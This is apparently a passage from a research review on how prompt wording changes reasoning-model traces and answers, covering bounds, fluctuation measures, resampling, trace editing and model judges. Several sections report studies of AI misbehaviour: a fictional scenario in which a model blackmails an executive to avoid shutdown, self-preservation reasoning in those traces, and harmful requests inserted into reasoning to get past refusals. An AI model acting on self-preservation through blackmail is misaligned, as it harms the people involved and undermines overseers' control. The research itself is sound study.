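The paper's own definitions appear to make A smaller. Both prompts start from the same state, h₀ = 0, so the inputs to the first step differ only by δ. The Lipschitz condition then gives ‖ε₁‖ ≤ C‖δ‖, so A is at most C. Since C is less than C/(1 − γ) whenever γ is between 0 and 1, the bound rises.

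The table shows both cases for γ = 0.5 and C = 1 and gives the bound as a multiple of ‖δ‖. The last column leaves out the A term, for a reason explained below.

| Steps K | Bound with A = 1 | Bound with A = 3 | Bound without the A term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 2.13 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 2.06 | 1.88 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With A = 1, the largest value the definitions allow, the bound rises from 1.5 towards 2. With A = 3, it falls from 2.5 towards 2, as the paper claims. But if A = 3, the difference after one step can be as large as 3, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 2.5. The bound falls only when A exceeds C/(1 − γ), and in all those cases the theorem is false for a single step (K = 1).

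The problem seems to come from a line in the appendix. The proof correctly derives a term γ^K‖ε₀‖, where ε₀ is the difference before the first step, and then replaces ε₀ with ε₁ without explanation. Since both prompts start from zero, ε₀ is zero and the term should disappear. The last column of the table also rises and still has to be considered.

None of the appendices adds the missing condition. A later theorem defines A differently, as a limit on the difference before the first step. That definition would make sense if the model had already processed the prompt and the two wordings had put it in different states. The bound would then be valid for any A, and it would fall if the initial difference were large enough. But the paper starts both prompts from the same state, and it doesn't show that real models start far enough apart.

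The second conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. A bound only limits how large the effect can be, so a bound above zero doesn't show that any effect remains, and a rising bound doesn't show that longer reasoning makes models more sensitive. The theorem also assumes some damping, because it requires γ to be below 1.

### Output fluctuation in four models

The paper's experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on the proof. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested four models on MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA. They collected between 11 and 29 prompts for each model and benchmark from three programs that search for better prompts. Each model answered every question once with each prompt, at temperature zero.

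They measured output fluctuation, the entropy of the answers to a question divided by its largest possible value. With M prompts, and with p_i for the share of prompts that produce answer i,

$$\text{output fluctuation} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 M}$$

The score is 0 if every prompt produces the same answer and 1 if every prompt produces a different one. With 18 prompts, an even split between two answers gives 0.24.

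On MATH, the average fluctuation was 0.366 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.158 for a version of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The two models had used different prompts, 29 for the first and 18 for the second, so the researchers repeated the test with one shared set:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Llama3.1-8B | Accuracy, R1-distilled | Fluctuation, Llama3.1-8B | Fluctuation, R1-distilled | Fall in fluctuation |
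|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.9% | 65.4% | 0.375 | 0.147 | 61% |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.1% | 40.2% | 0.347 | 0.303 | 13% |
| GPQA | 28.1% | 30.0% | 0.470 | 0.404 | 14% |

The prompts therefore don't explain the difference on MATH. Accuracy may explain much of it, because it limits fluctuation much as it limits the flip rate. Fluctuation fell much more on the benchmark where accuracy rose by more than 16 points than where it rose by 2 to 5 points. Fluctuation on MATH also fell as accuracy rose between two versions of Llama3.1 that weren't trained on R1's traces. The 8B version had an accuracy of 46% and a fluctuation of 0.366, and the 70B version had 56% and 0.284.

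Some of the fluctuation may also come from how the answers were recorded. GPQA questions have four options, so the entropy of the chosen letters can't exceed 2 bits. With its own 20 prompts, Llama3.1-8B had a fluctuation of 0.467, or 0.467 × log₂ 20 = 2.02 bits. If the published figures are right, some of the recorded answers weren't one of the four letters. A model that learned to finish its answers in a consistent format would then look more stable, even if its choices were no more consistent.

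The two models differ in training as well as trace length. With only one run per prompt, the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs.

A better test of trace length would change the number of steps within one model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried this by telling models to reason in exactly K steps, with K from 1 to 16. The models didn't reliably follow the instruction, so the researchers grouped the responses by the number of steps they actually contained and pooled all the models and benchmarks. Fluctuation fell at first as the number of steps rose, then levelled off. If the more accurate models also wrote more steps, the same curve could appear even if extra steps had no effect.

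The paper's estimates of γ don't support its explanation either. On MATH, γ was 0.879 for the distilled model and 0.476 for Llama3.1-8B. With the same C, the long-run bound would be more than four times as high for the distilled model, yet its answers varied less. The estimates are also doubtful because the fitting procedure treats the upper bound as the actual difference.

### How a small difference grows inside a model

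The bound assumes that a small change in one state causes only a limited change in the next. This leaves out the most obvious way a change can grow, which is that even a tiny shift in probabilities can change which token the model writes.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, studied how such a difference develops inside the model. They changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", in 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered both versions at temperature zero. The share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong was 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 45.1% for Mistral-7B. Changing number formats had a more harmful effect than changing names in all three models. These figures leave out problems whose answers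 went from wrong to right, so they don't show how far accuracy fell.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Han and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the state at any layer into the token probabilities the model would give if it stopped there. They compared these probabilities for the original and altered problems. In Mistral-7B, the difference at layer 4 was about 1.7 times as large for problems whose answer flipped as for those whose answer stayed the same. At the last layer, this ratio was 9.9.

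Part of this growth is unavoidable, because flipped problems end in different answers by definition, so their final probabilities must differ. The earlier layers are more informative, but the signal there is modest. For each problem, Han and colleagues calculated the share of layers in which the difference grew. In Mistral-7B, a flipped problem had a higher share than a stable one about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The percentage was lower for the other two models.

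They also tried activation patching, copying internal states from the run on the original problem into the run on the altered one. They patched one layer at a time, at the tokens where the two versions differed. Of 60 flipped problems per model, patching restored the right answer in 43 for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3-8B, the effect of the rewording seems to pass through a few places where an intervention can stop it. In the other two models, it is more spread out.

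The analysis looks only at the token where the answer appears, and these aren't reasoning models, so it doesn't follow the effect from one step of a trace to the next. It does show that the effect of a change as small as "5 dollars" can grow while the model computes a single token. If that token comes early in a trace, the rest of the reasoning builds on it.

### How the first words can set the method

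In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) use "fork in the road" for a point where several ways to continue would work and the text so far doesn't show which one to choose. A model trained on solutions that simply take one of the paths may learn to choose based on irrelevant features of the prompt.

They tested this with two small models, of 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. Each problem was a list of definitions such as "n = 10; m = n + 12; k = m + 3" and asked for the value of one variable. The definitions formed two chains with the same starting point, and only one chain led to the target. A model working forwards from the start had to choose a chain in its first step. After training, the models were highly confident in this choice whether it was right or wrong.

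Nguyen and colleagues then shuffled the definitions, for example putting "m = n + 12" before "n = 10". This leaves the problem unchanged, but it could make the models choose the other chain. It is the clearest case here of a change that preserves meaning but alters the course of the reasoning, though the models were very small and trained on an artificial task.

Another of their experiments suggests how a restatement could prevent this. They trained the models on solutions that listed the variables the target depends on before choosing a chain. The 0.5B model then solved 93% of problems in a single attempt. A problem-definition stage may therefore help most when it collects the relevant information before the model chooses an approach. They don't report whether these models were also less affected by the order of the definitions.

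Nguyen and colleagues tested larger models, three distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and made each trace begin with a word such as "Okay", "Alright", "Let" or "To". Across four sets of mathematics problems, accuracy varied by up to 20% and trace length by a factor of up to 5.8, depending only on the first word. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were longer, revisited earlier steps more often and were generally more accurate.

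In one example, the 8B model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where the right answer is 146. In its normal trace, which began with "First", the model worked through the columns once, lost a digit when carrying and answered 116. When the trace began with "Okay", the model did the sum two ways, compared the results and answered 146.

More checking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. When asked for the capital of Greece, the 1.5B model answered Athens if its trace began with "The". If the trace began with "Okay", the model went back and forth between Athens and Thessaloniki and chose Thessaloniki. The formula q(1 − c) leaves out these errors.

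These experiments establish only half of the route from wording to answer. The researchers set the first word themselves, so the results show that it can change the method and the answer, but not how often a reworded prompt changes the first word. If the wording acts only through the first token t, its effect on accuracy is

$$\sum_t \left(P(t \mid x) - P(t \mid x')\right) P(\text{right} \mid t)$$

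Suppose a model always starts its answer with "Okay" or "To", and gets 80% of answers right after "Okay" and 60% after "To". A new template raises the probability of "Okay" from 48% to 52% on every question. If the model samples its tokens, accuracy rises by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points. At temperature zero, every answer now starts with "Okay" instead of "To", and accuracy rises by 20 points. Forks can therefore make a model look extremely sensitive at temperature zero when the new wording has barely changed its token probabilities.

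### When the prompt suppresses checking

A prompt can also affect the end of a trace by changing how much the model checks its work. The evidence for this comes from adding irrelevant text to prompts rather than rewording them. Irrelevant text can mislead a model if it looks like part of the problem. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding one irrelevant sentence to a school math problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

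Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, used text that no model should mistake for part of the problem. They placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before each question. On 500 problems from MATH, this cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning from 8,003 tokens to 3,762, a fall of 53%. With thinking off, its responses became only 19% shorter. All five models they tested on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems also reasoned less and scored lower:

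| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, with Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

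Most of the text missing from the shorter traces was checking that came after the model's first answer. In a separate analysis of MATH problems, Qwen3.5-27B reached its first candidate answer after 574 tokens without the added text and 516 with it, while the rest of the trace shrank from 4,115 tokens to 2,029.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether shorter traces were just ones that happened to need less checking. They took traces that Qwen3-32B had written with added text in the prompt, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue from the same point under different prompts. The trace ended within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, and in 21% with none. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 5% of the continuations with Shakespeare and 11% without. When the model rated its confidence in the same partial trace,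 it gave the highest rating 85% of the time with the 16,000 tokens and 41% without them.

Because the trace up to that point was identical, the difference must come from the prompt. This is good evidence that a prompt can keep affecting the reasoning after the model has restated the problem and found an answer. The added text probably lowers c in the earlier formula. Suppose two prompts each cause misreadings in 10% of runs, but the model catches 80% of them with one prompt and 50% with the other. The error rates are then 2% and 5%, although the prompts are equally easy to understand.

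Making the models check their work again recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces written with the Shakespeare text in the prompt. When that text stayed in the prompt, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% for Gemma 4 31B and from 67.8% to 68.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. When they removed the Shakespeare text before the extra check, Gemma reached 71.8%, close to its original 72.7%, but Qwen reached 69.3%, still well below its original 74.5%.

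Keeping the traces long doesn't fully solve the problem either. Rodionov and colleagues retrained Olmo-3, a 7B model, on examples that included irrelevant text. When MATH problems followed 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the retrained model wrote only 9% fewer reasoning tokens than on the problems alone, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. Trace length is thus a poor measure of how robust an answer is to changes in the prompt.

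It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary prompt variants, which don't add whole plays. But a few hundred irrelevant tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and one set of instructions can easily be that many tokens longer than another. If two templates differ greatly in length, a gap between their scores could arise because the model checks its work less on the longer one, even if it understands both equally well.

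## Methods for analysing reasoning traces

Descriptive methods compare finished traces to show where their text differs. Causal methods, such as the one Rodionov and colleagues used, cut or edit a trace and let the model continue, which shows whether a difference affects the answer.

### Dividing and aligning traces

Single tokens are too small to compare usefully, so researchers divide a trace into steps. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) lists the gap between tokens and thoughts as one of the main obstacles to analysing reasoning automatically. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) starts a new step at every blank line. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences, because a paragraph is more likely to mix several steps, and its traces averaged 144 sentences. Blank lines are easier to detect, but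 a prompt that makes a model use more of them will seem to produce more steps.

Bogdan and colleagues also had a model label each sentence with one of eight functions: setting up the problem, planning, recalling a fact, computing, expressing uncertainty, consolidating results, checking, and giving the final answer. Researchers can use these labels to compare the functions of sentences in two traces as well as their content.

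To align two traces, a program scores how similar each step in one is to each step in the other. It then looks for the matching with the highest total score that keeps both traces in order. Steps may be left unmatched, or several may be matched to one. The table shows an alignment of two invented traces for the 3.5-hour question. Word overlap is the number of distinct words and numbers that two passages share, divided by the number that appear in either.

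| Function | "How many minutes are there in 3.5 hours?" | "Convert 3.5 hours to minutes." | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | I need to find the number of minutes in 3.5 hours. | I need to convert 3.5 hours to minutes. | 0.50 |
| Fact | One hour has 60 minutes. | There are 60 minutes in an hour. | 0.33 |
| Computation | 3 × 60 = 180. The other 0.5 hours is 30 minutes. 180 + 30 = 210. | 3.5 × 60 = 210. | 0.17 |
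| Check | | 210 ÷ 60 = 3.5, so that is right. | 0 |

The traces first differ at the fourth word, "find" or "convert", but that difference is unimportant. Their computations are equivalent, because multiplying 3 and 0.5 by 60 separately and adding the results is the same as multiplying 3.5 by 60. The only important difference is the check at the end of the second trace.

Traces with similar text can also have different answers. If the first trace contained "The other 0.5 hours is 50 minutes", the word overlap with the correct sentence would be 0.75, higher than for any row in the table, but the answer would be 230.

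Embeddings partly solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. It would probably be high for the two setup sentences, but also for the sentences with 30 and 50 minutes, because those differ in only one number. For mathematics, it is safer to extract the equations and compare them separately.

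Two runs on an identical prompt also produce different text, so traces need a noise floor just as answers do. Let D(x, x′) be the average distance between a trace from wording x and one from wording x′, where distance is one minus similarity, and let D(x, x) be the average distance between two separate runs on x. The part due to wording is then

$$\text{excess distance} = D(x, x') - \frac{D(x, x) + D(x', x')}{2}$$

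If both wordings produce the same distribution of traces, the expected excess is zero. A positive excess shows that the wording changed the traces' text, but not that it changed the reasoning or the answer.

### Model judges and their own prompts

A model can also judge whether a trace is sound, but its judgment depends on the wording of its prompt. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, distinguish this effect, which changes only the measurement, from the effect of the prompt that generates the trace, which can change the reasoning itself.

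They used explanations of moral judgments about images, written by a model that can read images and text. These aren't traces from reasoning models, but the judging problem is similar. After checking that the explanations were sound, they inserted one of three types of error into some of them: an omission (a missing step that the conclusion needs), a contradiction, or a hallucination (a detail with no support in the image or text). They compared three judge prompts. The first was generic and asked whether the reasoning contained an error, the second defined the three types, and the third also told the judge to look for missing premises.

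| Judge prompt | False alarms on sound explanations | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

This matters even when a study uses the same judge prompt for all its traces. Suppose 40% of traces from one wording have an omission, compared with 20% from another, and the rest are sound. The judge will report a gap of

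$$(\text{share of omissions caught} - \text{false-alarm rate}) \times 20 \text{ points}$$

The measured difference is 2.2 points with the generic prompt, 11.8 with the definitions and 8 with the prompt aimed at omissions. The generic prompt would miss almost all of a large difference, and the prompt that catches the most omissions isn't the best one for measuring that difference.

Running a judge several times on the same explanation helps less than its single-call catch rate would suggest. Park and colleagues ran a judge five times on each of 50 explanations with an omission, and it caught the omission in 28.4% of calls. If every omission had been equally easy to catch, five calls would have caught 81% of them at least once, but they caught only 42%. The judge therefore seems to miss many omissions consistently, and averaging over calls can't correct that.

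The evidence on generation prompts is weaker. Park and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 an original prompt, a paraphrase and a stricter version that told it to use only visible or stated information. The judge found errors in 23%, 26% and 19% of the explanations. With only 50 scenarios per prompt, each rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The final answer can also influence how people judge the reasoning. In an experiment with 800 participants, people reported an error in 4% of the sound explanations when the answer matched the benchmark's label and in 27% when it didn't. They caught 41% of errors when the explanation used confident language and 50% when it was hedged. Model judges may not share these biases, but it makes sense to hide the answer from them where possible.

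### When only a summary is visible

Many of these methods need the full trace, and providers don't always return it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) excluded OpenAI's o1 because users couldn't see its reasoning. De Haan and colleagues (2026) worked with a summary of Claude's reasoning. Access can differ between models and change over time, so a study should record what the provider returned and when.

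An evaluator who sees only a summary of the reasoning trace can still measure answer flips and the noise floor, and can compare the amount of reasoning if the provider reports token counts. The summary may also show a large change of method. But it can't reliably show where two traces first diverge or how often the model expressed doubt, because the summariser may drop a hesitation or describe two different traces in the same words. The summariser's wording can also vary between runs.

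To cut a trace and continue it, a researcher needs the exact text and a way to make the model resume from it. All the experiments below that do this use models with public weights. With a closed model, a researcher can put a partial solution in the prompt instead, but the model may treat it differently from its own reasoning. Yang and colleagues found such a difference with harmful requests. In one family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, larger models resisted better than smaller ones when the request was in the user's prompt, but the smallest model resisted best when the request was inserted into the reasoning.

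### Cutting a trace and sampling again

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used truncation and resampling to find out when a model decides whether to refuse a request. They tested four open reasoning models on harmful and harmless prompts, as follows:

1. Generate eight traces for each prompt.
2. Cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
3. Generate eight responses from each cut, which makes 320 responses per prompt.
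4. Use four classifier models to label each response as a refusal or not, and calculate the refusal rate q for each cut.

They then averaged the following quantity over the traces:

$$\text{continuation variance} = E\left[4q(1-q)\right]$$

The measure is 0 if all eight responses from each cut reach the same decision, and 0.875 if each response is a coin flip. In all four models, it was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. A value of 0.2 could mean that the responses from every cut split about 94 to 6, or that just under a quarter of the cuts produced coin-flip decisions while each of the others always produced the same one.

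Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking after the first fifth of the trace rarely changes the decision. Low variance in the decision when the trace is cut there supports this only if the model can keep thinking after the cut. If it must respond immediately, low variance shows that its provisional decision is firm, but more thinking might still have changed it.

Continuation variance also doesn't show whether the decision came from the prompt or the start of the trace. The eight traces could help to separate the two, because the prompt probably determined the decision if all eight led to the same one, while the opening of the trace probably did if some always led to refusal and others never did. In another of their tests, a simple classifier predicted the final decision from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%, where guessing would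 give 50%. This suggests that the decision came from the prompt, so rewording a request might affect refusals mainly before the model has written any reasoning.

Resampling can also test whether an apparent change of position within a trace affects the final response. Ri and colleagues had three models label each sentence in a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. They then generated 100 responses from just before and just after each switch, and found no statistically significant change in the refusal rate for 71% to 92% of switches. Some of these switches may have had a modest effect, since a test of this size would often miss a shift of less than about 14 percentage points when the refusal rate is near 50%. But about three quarters of all switches came when at least 95%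 of responses already agreed, so most had little chance of affecting the outcome.

These results may not apply to difficult problems. Ri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's internal state early in the trace often revealed the final answer for easy questions, but much less clearly for hard ones.

### Finding influential sentences

Bogdan and colleagues tested individual sentences in mathematical reasoning. They chose ten problems that a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

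Their simpler measure was to interrupt the model after each sentence, add "Therefore, the final answer is" and record 100 answers. Calculations changed these answers the most, but a calculation may only carry out an earlier decision. For example, one problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Once the model has chosen this approach, it will almost certainly write 5 × 4 = 20, so the answer should be attributed mostly to the choice of approach.

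Counterfactual importance takes this into account. The researchers cut the trace just before a sentence and generate 100 continuations. They keep those in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning, using an embedding similarity below about 0.8 as the test. Let p₋(a) be the share of these continuations that give answer a, and p₊(a) the share when the original sentence stays in place. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

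$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p_-(a) \ln \frac{p_-(a)}{p_+(a)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. By this measure, planning and uncertainty (which includes backtracking) mattered more than calculation or recalling facts. If the same holds for other problems, researchers comparing two wordings should look first at the plans and changes of direction in the traces.

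Bogdan and colleagues checked these results with a method that blocks the model's attention to one sentence and measures how much later sentences change. The two methods' results were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. The methods partly measure different things, since blocking attention aims to capture direct effects and resampling also captures indirect ones. Even so, a correlation this weak gives only modest support for claims that any particular sentence is important.

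A model may also repeat a deleted idea later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the trace. They call the number of attempts needed the idea's resilience, and they measure importance using only the continuations without the idea.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI learns that an executive will shut it down and is having an affair. In traces that ended in blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them had almost no effect on the decision, while plans had more. By contrast, the simpler measure, which didn't allow for repetition, had given all types of sentence similar importance. These results don't show whether a statement about self-preservation honestly reports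 a motive.

This level of detail is expensive. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations.

### Locating where two wordings part

The same design can show where in a trace rewording takes effect. Suppose a model solves an item in 80% of runs with wording 1 and 60% with wording 2. The researcher collects a random sample of traces from wording 2, cuts them at several points and has the model continue each one with wording 1 in the prompt. The table gives two invented results.

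| Share of the trace kept from wording 2 | Accuracy if the effect enters early | Accuracy if the effect enters late |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% | 79% |
| 40% | 62% | 78% |
| 60% | 61% | 75% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

In the middle column, the first fifth of the trace accounts for 16 of the 20 points lost, which would be expected if wording 2 often led the model to misread the question. In the last column, most of the loss comes near the end instead, perhaps because wording 2 leads the model to check its work less. If accuracy stayed above 60% even with the whole trace in place, wording 2 must also affect the answer the model draws from a finished trace.

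As a control, the researcher should also continue the wording 2 traces with wording 2 still in the prompt. Average accuracy should stay near 60% at every cut, because the model is only completing ordinary runs. A clear departure from 60% would suggest that the cutting itself disturbs the model. Repeating the experiment with traces from wording 1 would show whether the effect is similar in the other direction.

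Macar and colleagues used this kind of swap, which they call transplant resampling, to study hints. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint had worked, they selected a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. When they moved progressively longer parts of each trace to a prompt without the hint, the hinted answer usually became more common gradually rather than at one sentence. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in traces written with the hint, which fits the earlier evidence that a prompt can suppress checking.

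The gradual rise is weaker evidence about the hint than it seems, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. Any trace that ends in a given answer would probably make that answer more likely as the model sees more of the trace, even without a hint. A random sample of hinted traces, whatever their answers, would avoid this problem. A hint also adds information, so it may affect the trace differently than an ordinary rewording does.

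In another of their experiments, which is closer to a prompt variant, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. The researchers changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. For each of eight résumés and each name, they generated 500 traces and continued each trace once from every sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified, for example, made rejection much more likely.

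Macar and colleagues compared names typical of Black women and white men and found that the name changed how often particular sentences appeared. These differences in frequency had a correlation of 0.25 with the sentences' effects on the decision. In a separate regression, the sentences accounted for an average of 78% of the name's effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The regression can't prove that the sentences caused the decisions, but the resampling supports that explanation.

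When compute is limited, it is better to estimate the average curve for two wordings from many traces with one continuation per cut. If the start of a trace has already settled the answer, ten continuations from the same cut give little more information than one. Many continuations from the same cut are useful for studying a particular sentence.

### Editing the trace

Some researchers change the text of a trace and see whether the model recovers. Von Recum and colleagues started with mathematics, science and logic problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved. They cut each model's own trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes and generated eight continuations. A model counted as recovered if at least five of the eight were correct.

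Recovery was usually close to complete, though it was weaker for early changes and smaller models. In one test at the 30% cut, recovery was 65% for a 1.5B model, 94% for an 8B model and 99% for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued the small model's altered traces, but the small model recovered in 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore seems to depend more on the model that continues the trace than on the one that began it.

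Recovering often took much more text. The table shows how the length of the trace changed in mathematics problems, leaving out the inserted text.

| Change to the trace | Median change in length, nine models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +6% | 0 to +404% |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −37% | −62 to +331% |
| Random characters in one step | +18% | +6 to +502% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | +158% | +53 to +665% |
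| Incorrect step | +16% | +9 to +390% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | +11 to +392% |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | +35% | +21 to +441% |

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus has the highest figure in every row except Wikipedia text, and its traces became four times longer even after a correct step. Much of its increase may therefore come from interrupting and restarting the model rather than from the content of the change.

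Paraphrasing is the most relevant change for prompt sensitivity because it aims to keep the meaning. It also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although recovery was still high. After most changes, the models expressed more doubt, with phrases such as "let me check". After a paraphrase, only 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in unaltered traces. The model that wrote the paraphrases had no reasoning training and seems to have removed many of the original expressions of doubt. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style, and seven of the nine wrote less.

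The loss of expressed doubt is a plausible reason for the lower accuracy, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The paraphrase rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other changes affected only one step. Adding "Wait" after a paraphrase at the 10% cut raised recovery on the logic problems by 3 points, so restoring one expression of doubt helped a little.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models, including closed ones, by putting a partial solution in the prompt. They used correct solutions to school mathematics problems and altered them in five ways. The table compares the models' accuracy when given the original partial solutions with their accuracy when given the altered ones.

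| Change to the partial solution | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 96% → 78% | 80% → 22% | 99% → 92% |
| Different unit | 95% → 86% | 83% → 50% | 99% → 91% |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 96% → 94% | 86% → 79% | 98% → 98% |
| Missing steps | 95% → 93% | 78% → 63% | 98% → 98% |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 98% → 97% | 99% → 93% | 99% → 99% |

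An arithmetic error reduced performance the most, especially in small models, which often carried the wrong number forward. In one problem, Gemini 3 Flash labelled the error a typo and recalculated the value. The results for units are less clear because some questions ask only "how long", so an answer in seconds may be correct. The abstract reports a 20 to 30% loss from unit changes even in the largest models, but the detailed results show losses of 1 to 8 points in the large models. Since the partial solutions came from an answer key, the study measures how well models check someone else's work, which may differ from how well they check their own.

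Yang and colleagues found much worse recovery. They placed an unhelpful passage at the very beginning of the trace. The passage either rambled, solved an unrelated question, solved a slightly altered version of the question, or solved the right question incorrectly. All four types reduced accuracy, in the most extreme case by 92% of its original level. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after full solutions to an altered question and after incorrect solutions, but even then accuracy reached only about half its normal level at best.

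The models could often recognise the same passages as unhelpful when asked directly. But when a 70B model failed after a short irrelevant opening, it continued the unrelated reasoning in 28 of 30 cases. Nearly all the failures included some rechecking, but only of the line of reasoning the model was already following.

von Recum and colleagues consider this setup less realistic and closer to an attack, because it doesn't use the model's own reasoning. The amount of correct reasoning before the change probably explains much of the disagreement. In their experiment, the model could return to its own earlier steps, while in the experiment by Yang and colleagues it had only the prompt. Their own results fit this explanation. When they inserted unrelated reasoning into logic problems at the 10% cut, adding "Wait" raised recovery by 21 points, which suggests that many models hadn't recovered without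 it.

A misreading caused by a prompt variant falls between the two cases. It comes at the start, so there is little correct reasoning to return to, but the model wrote it itself. Neither experiment therefore shows how often a model would recover from such a misreading.

### The objection to inserted text

The main objection to editing is that the model would rarely have written the inserted text. The model may ignore text that doesn't fit, which would make that kind of step look unimportant. The odd text may also disrupt its reasoning and make the model look more fragile than it normally is. In either case, the result may be weak evidence about ordinary reasoning.

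Resampling avoids this by having the model write the replacement. To study doubt, for example, Macar and colleagues generated many possible next sentences from the same point in a trace and kept those that expressed doubt. They compared these with sentences written by hand, taken from another model or taken from a different trace by the same model. All the sentences were meant to discourage blackmail or, in a second scenario, whistleblowing. The sentences from these other sources had effects close to zero, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences left the next part of the trace unchanged 25% of the time, compared with 11% for resampled ones.

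This is good evidence that inserted text can understate the effect of a step, at least in decisions of this kind. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a sentence chosen for expressing doubt can also contain something else, such as a decision to look for another solution, and an embedding filter may not separate the two. Resampling also can't easily test a step that the model almost never writes, because it might take thousands of attempts to find one.

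Editing is still the right method for studying text that comes from outside the model, such as the search results and error messages an agent reads. Inserting a mistake into this text can show whether the agent notices such mistakes and how far their effects spread through its trajectory. A reworded prompt is different because, once the model starts reasoning, the wording acts largely through text that the model writes itself. Resampling under both wordings is therefore the better way to study prompt sensitivity, provided the researcher has access to the full trace and the budget to sample the continuations.

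## Whether the trace reports what the wording did

Resampling can show where in a trace a change of wording takes effect, but it needs the full trace and many runs. Reading the traces takes far less work. If a model answers 210 to "How many minutes are there in 3.5 hours?" and 230 to "Convert 3.5 hours to minutes.", the natural next step is to compare the two traces to find where they diverge. Many researchers treat traces as explanations of a model's behavior. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning (CoT) also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

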